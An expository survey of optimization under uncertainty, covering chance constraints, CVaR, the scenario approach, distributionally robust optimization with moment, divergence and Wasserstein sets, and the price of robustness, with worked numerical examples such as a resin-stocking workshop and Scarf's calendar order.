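The function F is positive when the condition fails. In *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) describe the chance constraint as a compromise, because meeting the condition for every value of ξ may be too costly or impossible.

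### Individual and joint constraints

An individual chance constraint covers a single condition. A joint chance constraint requires several conditions to hold together with probability at least 1 − ε, which is stricter than imposing each separately with the same ε. Suppose the workshop's resin and machine time each run short in 5% of weeks. If the shortages are independent, at least one occurs in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of weeks. With 30 such conditions, at least one shortage occurs in 79% of weeks, even though every individual constraint is satisfied.

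The 1959 paper *Chance-Constrained Programming* was soon followed by work on joint constraints. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* shows that under certain restrictions, problems with random right-hand sides or normally distributed coefficients become ordinary nonlinear programs.

Dividing the permitted failure probability among the conditions satisfies a joint constraint, because the probability that at least one condition fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities (Bonferroni's inequality). If two conditions each have a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance that either fails is therefore at most 5%. This method is too cautious when failures tend to coincide. If resin and machine time always ran short in the same weeks, the workshop would fail in only 2.5% of weeks, half the permitted 5%, and would have more protection than it needed.

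### The exact form for normal errors

Take one linear constraint, aᵀx ≤ b, whose coefficients a are normally distributed with mean ā and covariance matrix V. The total aᵀx is then also normal, with mean āᵀx and standard deviation √(xᵀVx), so

P(aᵀx ≤ b) = Φ((b − āᵀx) / √(xᵀVx))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is at least 1 − ε exactly when

āᵀx + z√(xᵀVx) ≤ b, with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)

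The second term has the same form as the protection term of an ellipsoidal uncertainty set, with z in place of the radius Ω. For an ε of 5%, z is 1.645, while the general bound exp(−Ω²/2) would require a radius of 2.45 for the same guarantee. The constraint is convex when ε is at most 50%. Calafiore and El Ghaoui show that the same conversion works for a wider class of "radial" distributions.

Suppose the amount of resin needed for the workshop's weekly plan is normally distributed, with a mean of 110 kilograms and a standard deviation of 5 kilograms. To run short in at most 5% of weeks, the workshop must have 110 + 1.645 × 5 = 118.2 kilograms in stock.

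### Why most cases are hard

Outside such special cases, chance constraints pose two difficulties. The first is that the set of permitted plans may not be convex. Suppose an investor wants to avoid any loss with a probability of at least 95% and can choose between two bonds, each with an independent 4% probability of default. The investor can put all the money in either bond but cannot split it between them, because the probability of at least one default is 7.84%.

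Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2022), in *Chance-constrained optimization under limited distributional information*, give a joint example. The planner wants to minimize x₁ + x₂, and two random requirements, ω₁ and ω₂, must both be met with a probability of at least 60%:

2x₁ − x₂ ≥ ω₁ and x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ ω₂

The two requirements have nine possible pairs of values. The plan (0.55, 0.35) meets both requirements with a probability of 66%, and the plan (0.5, 0.5) with a probability of 70%, but for the plan halfway between them the probability is only 46%. An algorithm that moves step by step through permitted plans can therefore get stuck far from the best one. If there are 1,000 equally likely scenarios and the plan may fail the requirements in 50 of them, there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose those 50. Solvers handle such problems with one yes-or-no variable per scenario, but the problem is NP-hard in general.

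The second difficulty is calculating the failure probability of even a single plan. For a linear constraint with coefficients spread uniformly over a box, Nemirovski and Shapiro note that no efficient algorithm can do this to high accuracy unless P = NP. Simulation works for any distribution but is slow for rare failures. Estimating a failure rate of 0.01% to within about a tenth of its value takes a million draws. The permitted set is convex in some important cases, and the probability is easy to compute in others, but Nemirovski and Shapiro call the combination a "rare commodity".

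### Conditional value at risk

One substitute for the chance constraint limits the average violation over the worst cases instead of the probability of failure. Let Z = F(x, ξ) be the amount by which the plan breaks the condition, with negative values for slack. The value at risk (VaR) is the lowest level that Z exceeds with probability at most ε, so the chance constraint is equivalent to VaR ≤ 0. For a continuous distribution, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of Z over the worst fraction ε of cases. CVaR is never below VaR, so requiring CVaR ≤ 0 is a safe approximation, meaning that any plan that meets it also satisfies the chance constraint.

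Its practical appeal comes from a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, derived:

CVaR = min over τ of { τ + E[max(Z − τ, 0)] / ε }

Raising τ increases the first term at a rate of 1 and lowers the second at a rate of P(Z > τ)/ε. These rates are equal when Z exceeds τ with probability ε, so the best τ is the VaR. The planner can minimize over x and τ together, and the problem is convex whenever F is convex in x. With finitely many scenarios and linear constraints, it is a linear program with one extra variable per scenario.

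Nemirovski and Shapiro show why this approximation is a natural choice. A failure probability is the average of a step function that is 1 if the condition fails and 0 otherwise. They replace the step function with convex, nondecreasing functions that are never below it, and the one that gives the tightest bound leads to CVaR. An exponential function gives a looser bound, which they call the Bernstein approximation, but this bound is much easier to compute when there are many independent errors.

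For normal errors and an ε of 5%, CVaR is 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. The workshop would have to stock 120.3 kilograms instead of 118.2 and would run short in only 2% of weeks. The CVaR margin is 25% larger than necessary at this ε, but the excess shrinks as the requirement gets stricter, falling to 6% at an ε of 0.01%. Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, prove that as ε approaches zero, the relative extra cost vanishes for light-tailed distributions such as the normal. For heavy-tailed ones, the CVaR solution stays more expensive by a constant factor, though simply rescaling it removes most of this excess.

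CVaR also answers the objection that chance constraints limit how often a plan fails but not how badly. Suppose an insurer wants to maximize expected profit and to lose money in at most 5% of years. It sells flood policies for 50 dollars that pay 1,000 dollars if a certain river floods, which happens in 4% of years. Each policy earns 10 dollars on average, and the chance constraint holds for any number of policies, so the best plan is to sell as many as possible. With 1,000 policies, the insurer loses 950,000 dollars in a flood year.

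*Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) argues that CVaR quantifies the losses beyond VaR. In the worst 5% of years, the insurer loses an average of 750 dollars per policy, so a CVaR limit of 75,000 dollars would allow only 100 policies. The choice of measure matters less when all plans have the same shape of loss distribution. For example, if losses are normal and the required average return is binding, the same portfolio minimizes variance, VaR and CVaR.

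CVaR is harder to estimate, however, because it depends on the rarest outcomes. With 100 scenarios and an ε of 5%, only the five worst determine it. Minimizing CVaR over a sample is also sample average approximation, so the lowest CVaR found is too low on average.

### The scenario approach

The scenario approach of Calafiore, Campi and Garatti avoids calculating probabilities. The planner draws N independent scenarios and finds the best plan that satisfies the constraints in all of them. If the constraints are convex in x, this is an ordinary convex problem. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a simple condition on the number of scenarios. With d decision variables, the solution has a failure probability of at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, if

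N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

For 10 variables, an ε of 5% and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶, this is 40 × (13.8 + 10), or 953 scenarios. The confidence level accounts for the chance that the sampled scenarios are unrepresentative. Increasing it takes relatively few additional scenarios, because β appears inside a logarithm. Raising the confidence to 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ requires 1,322 scenarios, whereas reducing ε to 1% instead requires 4,764.

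The formula simplifies an exact condition, which requires that N independent trials, each failing with probability ε, produce fewer than d failures with probability at most β. In the example, 643 scenarios satisfy this condition. The one-variable case shows where it comes from. If the workshop stocks enough resin for the largest need in N sampled weeks, the stock is too low in more than a share ε of weeks only if no sampled week was among the share ε with the highest need, which has probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. With d variables, at most d scenarios determine the solution of a convex problem. The others resemble fresh tests that the plan has passed, so the guarantee covers the plan that the optimizer selected.

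Campi and colleagues used the method to design a controller for a system with four uncertain parameters. If the parameters were known exactly, a controller could cancel the disturbances completely. The controller designed from 5,206 scenarios keeps the output variance below 1.16 for at least 99% of the possible systems. A controller designed for the nominal parameter values gives a lower variance on the nominal system, but its variance exceeds 1.16 on some others.

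The guarantee holds for every distribution, but it makes the solution more cautious than the planner needs. With 10 variables and 953 scenarios, the solution's average failure probability is at most d/(N + 1), or about 1%, although the planner would have accepted 5%. The number of scenarios also grows in proportion to 1/ε. Choi, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization*, calculate that an ε of 0.1% and a confidence of 95% require 7,992 scenarios even with a single variable. The exact condition would require 2,995, which is still a lot for a controller that must solve the problem in real time.

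Choi and colleagues test a scaled version of the plan against each scenario. Scaling makes the constraints stricter, so moderately rare scenarios can stand in for extremely rare ones. For a scaling factor s, the number of scenarios grows in proportion to ε^(−1/sᵅ), where α describes how quickly the tails of the distribution fall off. For normal errors α is 2, so a factor of 1.5 changes the exponent from −1 to −0.44. The method needs assumptions about the tails and the constraints, and it guarantees feasibility only if ε is small enough.

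### When the distribution is an estimate

The scenarios must come from the true distribution. If the planner draws them from a fitted model, the guarantee applies only to that model. Collecting 953 scenarios from weekly records would take more than 18 years.

An optimizer usually uses the whole permitted failure rate, because extra protection costs money. If the estimated distribution is slightly too favourable, the true failure rate then exceeds the limit. Suppose the weekly resin need is normally distributed, and the workshop stocks its estimated mean plus 1.645 times its estimated standard deviation. With estimates from 10 past weeks, it runs short 7.6% of the time on average, instead of the intended 5%. With 20 weeks the rate is 6.2%, and with 100 weeks it is 5.2%.

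Picking the plan with the lowest estimated need makes this worse. With ten equally good plans, 20 separate weeks of data on each and a known standard deviation, the workshop runs short about 10% of the time. *Distributionally robust joint chance constraints* warns that replacing an unknown distribution with an estimate can lead to over-optimistic solutions that often violate the true chance constraint.

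Using the sample directly, without fitting a distribution, does not solve the problem. Deo and Murthy optimized a transportation plan on 1,000 observations while capping the share of observations in which it failed at a target rate. For every target below 1%, the plan's true failure rate was clearly above the target, and it never fell below 0.1%, however strict the target. A plan that fails in 0.05% of cases has a 61% chance of showing no failures in 1,000 observations, so that many observations are too few to distinguish it from a much safer plan.

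Better statistical estimates help reduce constraint violations. *Chance-Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow Using Constraint-Informed Statistical Estimation* (2025) plans electricity generation under uncertain forecasts. It fits a distribution directly to the few combined quantities that enter each constraint, whereas the usual method fits one to all the forecast errors together. Violations on new data were lower and varied less than with the usual method, but they remained higher for skewed errors from the Nord Pool market than for simulated heavy-tailed ones.

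*A q-Tsallis Safe Approximation for Chance-Constrained Programs* (2026) tests a stricter alternative to CVaR on Brazilian shares from 2022 to 2025. Its portfolios exceeded the loss limit about a quarter as often as CVaR portfolios, but their average loss on the worst 5% of days was almost the same. According to the paper, there is a selection bias because the optimizer picks portfolios with small tail losses in the training data. In one test period of 250 days, violations were so rare that random variation was larger than the average violation rate.

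Fresh data can restore the guarantee. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) describes methods that set aside a calibration sample and use it to check feasibility after solving. They rely on conformal prediction, which ranks a new observation among earlier ones. Suppose the workshop has fixed its plan, records how much resin it needs in each of 19 new weeks, and then stocks the largest of those amounts. The next week's need is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the probability that it exceeds the stock is at most 5%, whatever the distribution.

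This is an average over possible calibration samples, and an unlucky sample can still give too little stock. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 5%, the workshop needs 59 weeks of data, the same number that the scenario condition requires for one variable. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) derives results of each theory from the other. Even this guarantee leaves a small probability of a bad sample, and *Data-Driven Moment-Based Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2021) points out that there may then be no limit on how far the constraint is missed.

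### A margin that holds for every distribution

Suppose the workshop trusts its mean and standard deviation but not the assumption of a normal distribution. The much larger multiplier for this case, such as 9.95 for an ε of 1%, has a short derivation. Let Z be the deviation from the mean in standard deviations. For any positive k and u, Z ≥ k implies (Z + u)² ≥ (k + u)², so Markov's inequality gives

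P(Z ≥ k) ≤ E(Z + u)² / (k + u)² = (1 + u²) / (k + u)²

The bound is lowest for u = 1/k, where it equals 1/(1 + k²). Setting this equal to ε gives

k = √((1 − ε)/ε)

For an ε of 5%, k is √19, or 4.36. No smaller multiplier works for every distribution. With a multiplier of 4, for instance, the need could be 4.1 standard deviations above the mean in 5.6% of weeks and 0.24 below it in all others. The workshop would run short in those 5.6% of weeks, even though the mean and standard deviation were correct.

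| Permitted failure rate | Known normal distribution | CVaR of the same normal distribution | Any distribution with this mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 2.06 | 4.36 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 9.95 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.37 | 31.6 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 3.96 | 100 |

If the allowed chance of a shortage is 5%, the workshop needs 131.8 kilograms of resin instead of 118.2. The larger stock also limits the size of the shortages. Küçükyavuz and Jiang report that when the mean and covariance are known, the worst-case versions of an individual chance constraint and its CVaR approximation are equivalent, so the average need in the worst 5% of weeks is at most 131.8 kilograms for any distribution with the given mean and variance.

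The difference becomes much larger for rare failures. Deo and Murthy ask how much more capacity an electricity distributor needs to halve the probability of a shortage from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If demand is known to be normally distributed, the safety margin grows by 6%. A margin that protects against every distribution with the same mean and covariance grows by 41%, from a level that is already ten times as high. They prove that costs become exponentially higher than necessary with this broader protection.

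Knowing a little more about the distribution reduces the margin considerably. The distributions that require a multiplier of 4.36 put all their probability on two values, which is implausible for resin needs. If the planner also knows that the distribution has a single peak, a multiplier of 2.81 is enough at 5%, and the stock falls to 124 kilograms. Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe a power-system study with two wind farms in which this kind of assumption consistently lowered the cost of the protected plan.

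## Distributionally robust optimization

A margin that works for every distribution with a given mean and variance protects a constraint. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) applies the same idea to expected costs. The planner chooses an ambiguity set 𝒫 of probability distributions and solves

minimize over x: max over P in 𝒫 of E_P F(x, ξ)

where E_P is the average under the distribution P. Each decision x counts at its expected cost under whichever distribution in 𝒫 is worst for it.

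Stochastic programming and robust optimization are the two extremes of distributionally robust optimization. If 𝒫 contains a single distribution, the maximum has no effect and the problem is an ordinary stochastic program. If 𝒫 contains every distribution on an uncertainty set U, the worst one puts all its probability on the worst point of U, because an average cannot exceed the largest value. Suppose a plan costs 100 dollars in a dry month and 400 in a wet one. A planner who knows that 20% of months are wet expects a cost of 160 dollars, and one who knows nothing about the weather must plan for 400. If the planner knows only that between 10% and 30% of months are wet, the worst expected cost is 190 dollars.

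The survey by Kuhn and colleagues connects this criterion to the Ellsberg paradox. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix, even when they can choose which colour to bet on. This preference explains why the criterion appeals to people, but not why they should use it. A stronger, statistical argument is that if the true distribution is in 𝒫, the true expected cost of the chosen decision is at most the computed value, however the optimizer arrived at that decision.

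### Moment sets and Scarf's order rule

A moment set contains all distributions with certain averages, such as a given mean and variance. Scarf's 1958 problem is the standard example. A shop buys a calendar for 2 dollars, sells it for 10 and throws away what is left over. Demand D has a mean μ of 100 and a standard deviation σ of 30, and the shop must choose its order q in advance. Its profit is

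10 min(q, D) − 2q = 10D − 10 max(D − q, 0) − 2q

The first term averages 1,000 dollars for every distribution in the set, so only the lost sales, max(D − q, 0), matter for the worst case. Any number z satisfies max(z, 0) = (|z| + z)/2, and the average of |D − q| is at most the square root of the average of (D − q)². Therefore

E max(D − q, 0) ≤ ½ [√(σ² + (q − μ)²) − (q − μ)]

The two sides are equal if D is always the same distance from q, so the worst distribution has only two possible values, one on each side of the order. Substituting the bound into the profit and setting the derivative to zero gives Scarf's rule:

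q = μ + (σ/2) [√(β/(1 − β)) − √((1 − β)/β)]

The critical ratio β is the profit lost on a missing calendar divided by the sum of that profit and the loss on a leftover one. Here it is 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8, so the bracket is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the shop orders 122.5 calendars. The worst demand distribution for this order puts demand at 85 with 80% probability and at 160 otherwise, and the shop then earns 680 dollars on average. If the shop knew that demand was normally distributed, it would order 125.2 calendars, the level that demand stays below 80% of the time, and expect to earn 716 dollars. Scarf's profit forecast is 36 dollars lower, but his order is only 2.7 calendars smaller and earns just 36 cents less on average when demand is normal.

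The rule needs a correction for products with a thin margin, because demand cannot be negative. For small orders, the worst distribution has zero demand with probability σ²/(μ² + σ²), here 8.3%, and a demand of 109 otherwise. Each calendar then has at most a 91.7% chance of selling and brings in at most 9.17 dollars on average. If a calendar costs the shop more than 9.17 dollars, every order loses money under this distribution, so the shop orders nothing. In general, the best robust order is zero if β is below σ²/(μ² + σ²).

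| Critical ratio | Scarf's order | Best order for normal demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 50.7 |
| 0.10 | 60.0 | 61.6 |
| 0.50 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.80 | 122.5 | 125.2 |
| 0.95 | 161.9 | 149.3 |
| 0.99 | 247.7 | 169.8 |

The robust order can be smaller or larger than the normal one. The two differ most at extreme ratios, where the best order depends on the tails of the distribution, which are hard to infer from the mean and variance.

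The two values in Scarf's worst distribution depend on how much the shop orders, so the shop cannot find that distribution once and then solve an ordinary stochastic program. A planner can do this with some other moment sets. If the planner knows the range of a single uncertain quantity, its mean and its mean absolute deviation, and the cost is convex in that quantity, the worst distribution puts all its probability on the two ends of the range and the mean. For a demand between 0 and 200 with a mean of 100 and a mean absolute deviation of 24, it gives each end a probability of 12% and the mean 76%, whatever the shop orders.

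The mean and variance are usually estimates too. Delage and Ye (2010) therefore let the mean vary within an ellipsoid around its estimate and put an upper limit on the spread. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the planner can choose the size of the ellipsoid and the limit on the spread so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence. But even if the mean and variance were known exactly, the set would contain many distributions, including some that a large sample would clearly rule out.

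### Reweighting the observed outcomes

Another approach is to start from an estimated distribution P̂, usually the observed frequencies, and include every distribution that is close to it. One measure of closeness is relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P, P̂) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / p̂ᵢ)

It is zero if the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The ambiguity set contains all P with D(P, P̂) ≤ r, where r is the radius. If Fᵢ is the cost in scenario i, the worst expected cost is

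min over λ > 0 of { λr + λ log Σ p̂ᵢ exp(Fᵢ/λ) }

This dual replaces a search over distributions with a search over one number. To see why it holds, let M = Σ p̂ᵢ exp(Fᵢ/λ), and define a reweighted distribution Q with probabilities qᵢ = p̂ᵢ exp(Fᵢ/λ)/M. For every P in the set,

0 ≤ D(P, Q) = D(P, P̂) − E_P F/λ + log M

Rearranging gives E_P F ≤ λr + λ log M. The two sides are equal if P = Q and λ is chosen so that Q lies exactly at the radius.

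The worst distribution therefore multiplies each estimated probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the cost. The next table shows this for four equally likely costs and a radius of about 0.25. For this radius, the best λ is about 144, so the factor doubles with every additional 100 dollars of cost.

| Cost (dollars) | Estimated probability | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 6.7% |
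| 100 | 25% | 13.3% |
| 200 | 25% | 26.7% |
| 300 | 25% | 53.3% |

The expected cost rises from 150 to 227 dollars. A smaller radius makes λ larger and the weights more even. At a radius of log 4, or about 1.39, all the weight is on the cost of 300 dollars.

Another measure of closeness is the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative changes in the probabilities. With a radius of r, the worst expected cost is at most the estimated mean plus √r standard deviations of the cost, and it equals this bound unless that would require a negative probability. Minimizing the worst expected cost therefore penalizes decisions whose costs vary a lot in the sample. Conditional value at risk at level ε is also a worst expected cost, taken over all distributions that give no scenario more than 1/ε times its estimated probability.

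No distribution in these sets gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under P̂. If P̂ consists of observed frequencies, the worst expected cost therefore cannot exceed the highest cost in the sample. This is a serious gap when dangerous outcomes are too rare to have occurred yet.

### Moving probability at a cost

Wasserstein sets close this gap by letting probability move to outcomes that are not in the sample. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare two distributions to two piles of dirt. The type-1 Wasserstein distance, the simplest, is the least total work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it travels. The ambiguity set contains every distribution within distance ε of the sample.

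Suppose the shop has recorded demands of 70, 90, 110 and 130, and ε is 5. The set then includes the distribution in which all four demands are 5 higher. Moving a quarter of the probability by 20 takes the same work, so the set also includes the distribution in which the demand of 130 becomes 150. For the same reason, it includes one in which 1% of the probability moves by 500.

The dual for the worst expected cost has one term per observation ξᵢ:

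min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + (1/n) Σ max over z of [F(x, z) − λ‖z − ξᵢ‖] }

The number λ acts as a price per unit of distance. Let L be the steepness of the cost, the most that F can change when ξ moves by one unit. At a price of L, no move is worth its cost, so the inner maximum is simply F(x, ξᵢ). The worst expected cost is therefore at most

sample average + ε × L

If F is convex in ξ and ξ can take any value, the two are equal, because a tiny probability mass can move far enough in the steepest direction to use up the budget. If ξ has a limited range, the worst case can be lower.

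The protection can change the decision only if the steepness L depends on x. Suppose the shop minimizes the cost of misjudging demand, which is 8 dollars for each missing calendar and 2 for each leftover one. With no upper limit on demand, L is 8 for every order. The protection then adds the same 40 dollars to the expected cost of every possible order, so the shop chooses the same order as under sample average approximation (SAA).

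An investor's choice does change. When the asset returns move by one unit of Euclidean distance, the return of a portfolio with shares xⱼ changes by at most √(Σxⱼ²), and this limit is lower when the investor spreads the money across assets. Suppose two assets have average past returns of 7% and 6%, and ε is 2 percentage points. Putting everything in the first asset guarantees an expected return of 7 − 2 = 5%. Putting 69% in the first and 31% in the second guarantees 5.18%, which is the best possible. Without protection, the investor would put everything in the first asset because of a one-percentage-point difference that may be an estimation error.

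Statisticians call such a penalty regularization. In a linear regression that minimizes the average absolute error, the steepness of the error with respect to the input data is the norm of the coefficients. Protecting against errors in the inputs therefore adds ε times this norm to the average error. Researchers had long used such penalties to keep models from fitting noise, and DRO provides an interpretation of the weight ε as how far the true distribution may be from the sample.

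### Choosing the radius

A radius of zero gives SAA, including its optimistic bias, and a very large radius makes the data irrelevant. The most cautious way to choose the radius is to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with a probability of, say, 95%. The computed value is then an upper bound on the true expected cost with the same probability.

Shrinking a Wasserstein set can take a great deal of data. *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) gives a radius that shrinks at the rate N^(−1/d) for N observations of d uncertain quantities, if d is at least 2. With ten quantities, halving the radius takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many observations. A better estimate would not help much because, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, even the best possible choice of N points approaches the true distribution no faster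 than N^(−1/d).

A planner with a single problem needs to get only the cost of the decisions right, so the set does not have to cover the whole distribution. The average cost of a fixed decision over N observations has an error of order 1/√N, regardless of how many quantities are uncertain. For relative-entropy sets, a radius proportional to 1/N is enough for a valid upper limit on the cost of a fixed decision in large samples. At 95% confidence the radius is about 1.35/N, which adds 0.16 standard deviations to the average cost when there are 100 observations.

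Cross-validation instead selects the radius whose decisions have the lowest loss on held-out data. This aims at a good decision and often gives a radius much smaller than coverage would require, but it does not guarantee that the computed value is an upper bound. This lowest loss is also too optimistic as a forecast because of the optimizer's curse.

Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, look for the best forecast of a decision's cost without requiring an ambiguity set. A forecast can be any continuous function of the decision and the observed frequencies, and the planner picks the decision with the lowest forecast. The probability that the true cost exceeds the forecast must fall at least as fast as exp(−rN), whatever the true distribution. The best forecast is the lowest one that meets this requirement.

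The answer is the worst expected cost over all distributions P with D(P̂, P) ≤ r. By Sanov's theorem, a sample of size N from P has frequencies close to P̂ with probability about exp(−N × D(P̂, P)). If D(P̂, P) is below r, P produces such samples more often than the planner tolerates errors, so the forecast must be at least the expected cost under P. The forecast can ignore P when D(P̂, P) is above r, because P then produces such samples rarely enough. The requirement therefore leads to DRO, even though it is not stated in terms of a worst case.

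Here the estimate P̂ is the first argument of the relative entropy, whereas most earlier work on DRO made it the second. Reversing the order lets the set include distributions that give some probability to outcomes missing from the sample.

The radius r equals the required rate of decay in the probability of disappointment, and it does not shrink as data accumulate. Van Parys and colleagues show that for small r, the forecast exceeds the sample average by about √(2r) standard deviations of the costs. A rate of 0.05 therefore adds about 0.32 standard deviations, even with a million observations. At that rate, the probability of disappointment falls from the order of 0.7% at 100 observations to 0.005% at 200, up to factors that matter less as N grows. A planner who would accept a constant 5% risk does not need such a fast decline and can let the radius shrink. The proof assumes independent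 observations and a finite number of scenarios.

### When the worst distribution is implausible

Critics object that DRO protects against distributions nobody believes in. No shop's demand is always either 85 or 160, and the worst case in a Wasserstein set may put a tiny probability on an absurdly large demand. An implausible worst case can still lead to a sensible decision, as it does with Scarf's order of 122.5. But it can also make the planner pay for protection against something that cannot happen, and recent work tries to remove such distributions from the set.

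One way is to use known structure, such as independence between the uncertain quantities. Chaouach and colleagues build a small Wasserstein set for each quantity and allow only distributions that combine them independently. With ten independent quantities and sample size N, each radius shrinks like 1/√N instead of N^(−1/10). The confidence levels multiply, so ten sets with 99.5% confidence each give about 95% overall. If the quantities are dependent, the method fails because the combined set excludes the true distribution.

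In *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Papagoudis and Boskos (2026) divide the range of outcomes into regions and give each its own budget for moving probability. An ordinary Wasserstein set has a single budget, and the worst-case distribution can use all of it in the region that matters most to the decision. Their test uses 100 past incidents to place two fire stations in a long, narrow city, with each station responsible for part of it. At the same 70% confidence, the single budget is 0.319, and the regional budgets are 0.1, 0.195 and 0.109. The regional budgets add up to more, but no region can use another's. In 100 trials, the regional method gave a lower true expected cost 93 times for one station and 68 times for the other. They calibrated both sets by simulation from a narrow family of distributions that included the true one, and they leave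 guarantees for real samples to future work.

The ambiguity set can also contain the wrong distributions because the decision changes the uncertainty. A shop that raises its price will sell less, so the demand recorded at the old price doesn't predict its new sales well. In *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026) make the ambiguity set depend on the decision. In their main experiment, a seller chooses prices and order quantities for three products. The mean demand for each product falls with its own price and rises with the prices of the other two. One model centres its moment set on the mean and variance expected at the chosen prices, while the other always uses the historical values. They solved both models on 25 training sets of 100 scenarios and evaluated each solution on 30 test sets of 500 demands. They ran a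 similar comparison for facility location.

| Effect of letting the set depend on the decision | Pricing and ordering | Facility location |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in average cost on new data | up to 11% | up to 7% |
| Computing time | 2 to 25 times as long | 2 to 12 times as long |

In the pricing problem, average disappointment also fell by up to 65%, partly because cost forecasts were higher and partly because decisions were better. Average disappointment stayed positive under both models, so an ambiguity set does not remove the optimizer's curse if it is too small or in the wrong place. The gain was larger when prices had a stronger effect on mean demand, and it hardly depended on how prices affected the variance of demand.

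These figures favour the price-dependent model. The test demands followed the same formula that this model assumed, while a real seller would have to estimate how prices affect demand and could get it wrong. Rahimian and Mehrotra also plot the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals for the improvement, so the typical gain is probably smaller. Computing time limits the method to small problems for now. With three products and 5,000 scenarios, their algorithm needed about 25 minutes on average, while the model with historical values took less than one minute.

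## The price of robustness

Bertsimas and Sim's 2004 paper, *The Price of Robustness*, introduced the term for the value that a planner gives up for protection. Researchers use it for three quantities that can differ in size and even sign. The paint, knapsack and portfolio examples below maximize profit, value or return, and the others minimize cost.

### Three quantities under one name

Suppose the paint workshop knows that a drum of gloss needs between 1.9 and 2.1 kilograms of resin and earns between 25 and 35 dollars. The workshop still estimates 2 kilograms and 30 dollars, so the nominal plan is to make 20 drums of gloss and 60 of matt, for a predicted profit of 1,800 dollars. The robust plan maximizes the lowest possible profit among plans that are feasible for every resin need in the range. It is to make about 18.2 drums of gloss and 61.8 of matt.

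- The price at the nominal parameters is what the robust plan loses if the estimates are exactly right. It would earn 1,782 dollars, so this price is 18 dollars.
- The price at the worst-case parameters is the gap between the nominal plan's promise and the robust plan's guarantee. The guarantee is 1,691 dollars, so this price is 109 dollars.
- The price at the true parameters is what the nominal plan really earns minus what the robust plan really earns.

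The nominal price is never negative, because no feasible plan beats the nominal plan when the parameters equal their estimates. The worst-case price is at least as large as the nominal price if the uncertainty set contains the estimates. The true price can be positive or negative. To calculate it, suppose the workshop makes its gloss first, so any resin shortage reduces the output of matt.

| True resin need and profit per drum of gloss | Nominal plan earns | Robust plan earns | True price |
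|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 kg, 30 dollars | 1,800 | 1,782 | 18 |
| 1.9 kg, 35 dollars | 1,900 | 1,873 | 27 |
| 2.1 kg, 30 dollars | 1,760 | 1,782 | −22 |
| 2.1 kg, 25 dollars | 1,660 | 1,691 | −31 |

If gloss needs 2.1 kilograms of resin and earns 30 dollars, no plan can earn more than 1,782 dollars, so the predicted 1,800 is the wrong benchmark for the robust plan. If the resin need is equally likely to be 1.9 or 2.1 kilograms and the profit averages 30 dollars, the nominal plan earns 1,780 dollars on average and the robust plan 1,782. Protection then raises average profit by 2 dollars, although its nominal price is 18 dollars. When the distribution is known, the stochastic plan has the lowest average true price, which is the negative of the value of the stochastic solution.

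### What protection cost in four problems

In their first experiment, Bertsimas and Sim fill a knapsack from 200 items with known values and uncertain weights. Protecting against every weight being at its upper limit at once reduces the total value by 5.5%. Limiting the probability of overloading to 0.57% reduces it by only 1.54%. By their probability bound, this requires a budget Γ of about 37, so the plan allows for only about 37 of the 200 weights being at their upper limits. Since the values are certain, the nominal and worst-case prices are the same.

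The gain from weaker protection is much smaller in PILOT4, the fragile linear program from the NETLIB collection, because each row contains few uncertain numbers. Full protection worsens the objective by 7.1%, and weaker protection does only slightly better. If a row has four independent errors of equal size, and each is equally likely to be at its upper or lower limit, all four reach their upper limits 6.25% of the time. A planner who accepts failures at most 5% of the time therefore has to protect against the worst case. In a long row, independent errors mostly cancel, as the approximate budgets for a 5% failure rate show.

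| Uncertain numbers in the row | Budget Γ needed | Share of full protection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 25 | 9.2 | 37% |
| 200 | 24.3 | 12% |
| 2,000 | 74.6 | 4% |

The portfolio experiment divides one dollar among 150 stocks. The data come from *Robust Portfolio*, a page in the manual of the optimization package RSOME. Stock number i turns one dollar into 1.15 + i/3,000 dollars on average, give or take up to about 0.0236√i. Stock 1 therefore returns 1.150 ± 0.024, and stock 150 returns 1.200 ± 0.290. RSOME computes a guaranteed return of 1.1709 for Γ = 5. The other entries in the table follow from the same data.

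| Γ | Stocks held | Mean return | Guaranteed return within the budget | Return if every stock does its worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | only stock 150 | 1.200 | 1.200 | 0.910 |
| 5 | the 88 with the highest means | 1.184 | 1.171 | 0.946 |
| 20 | all 150 | 1.168 | 1.147 | 1.014 |
| 150 | only stock 1 | 1.150 | 1.127 | 1.127 |

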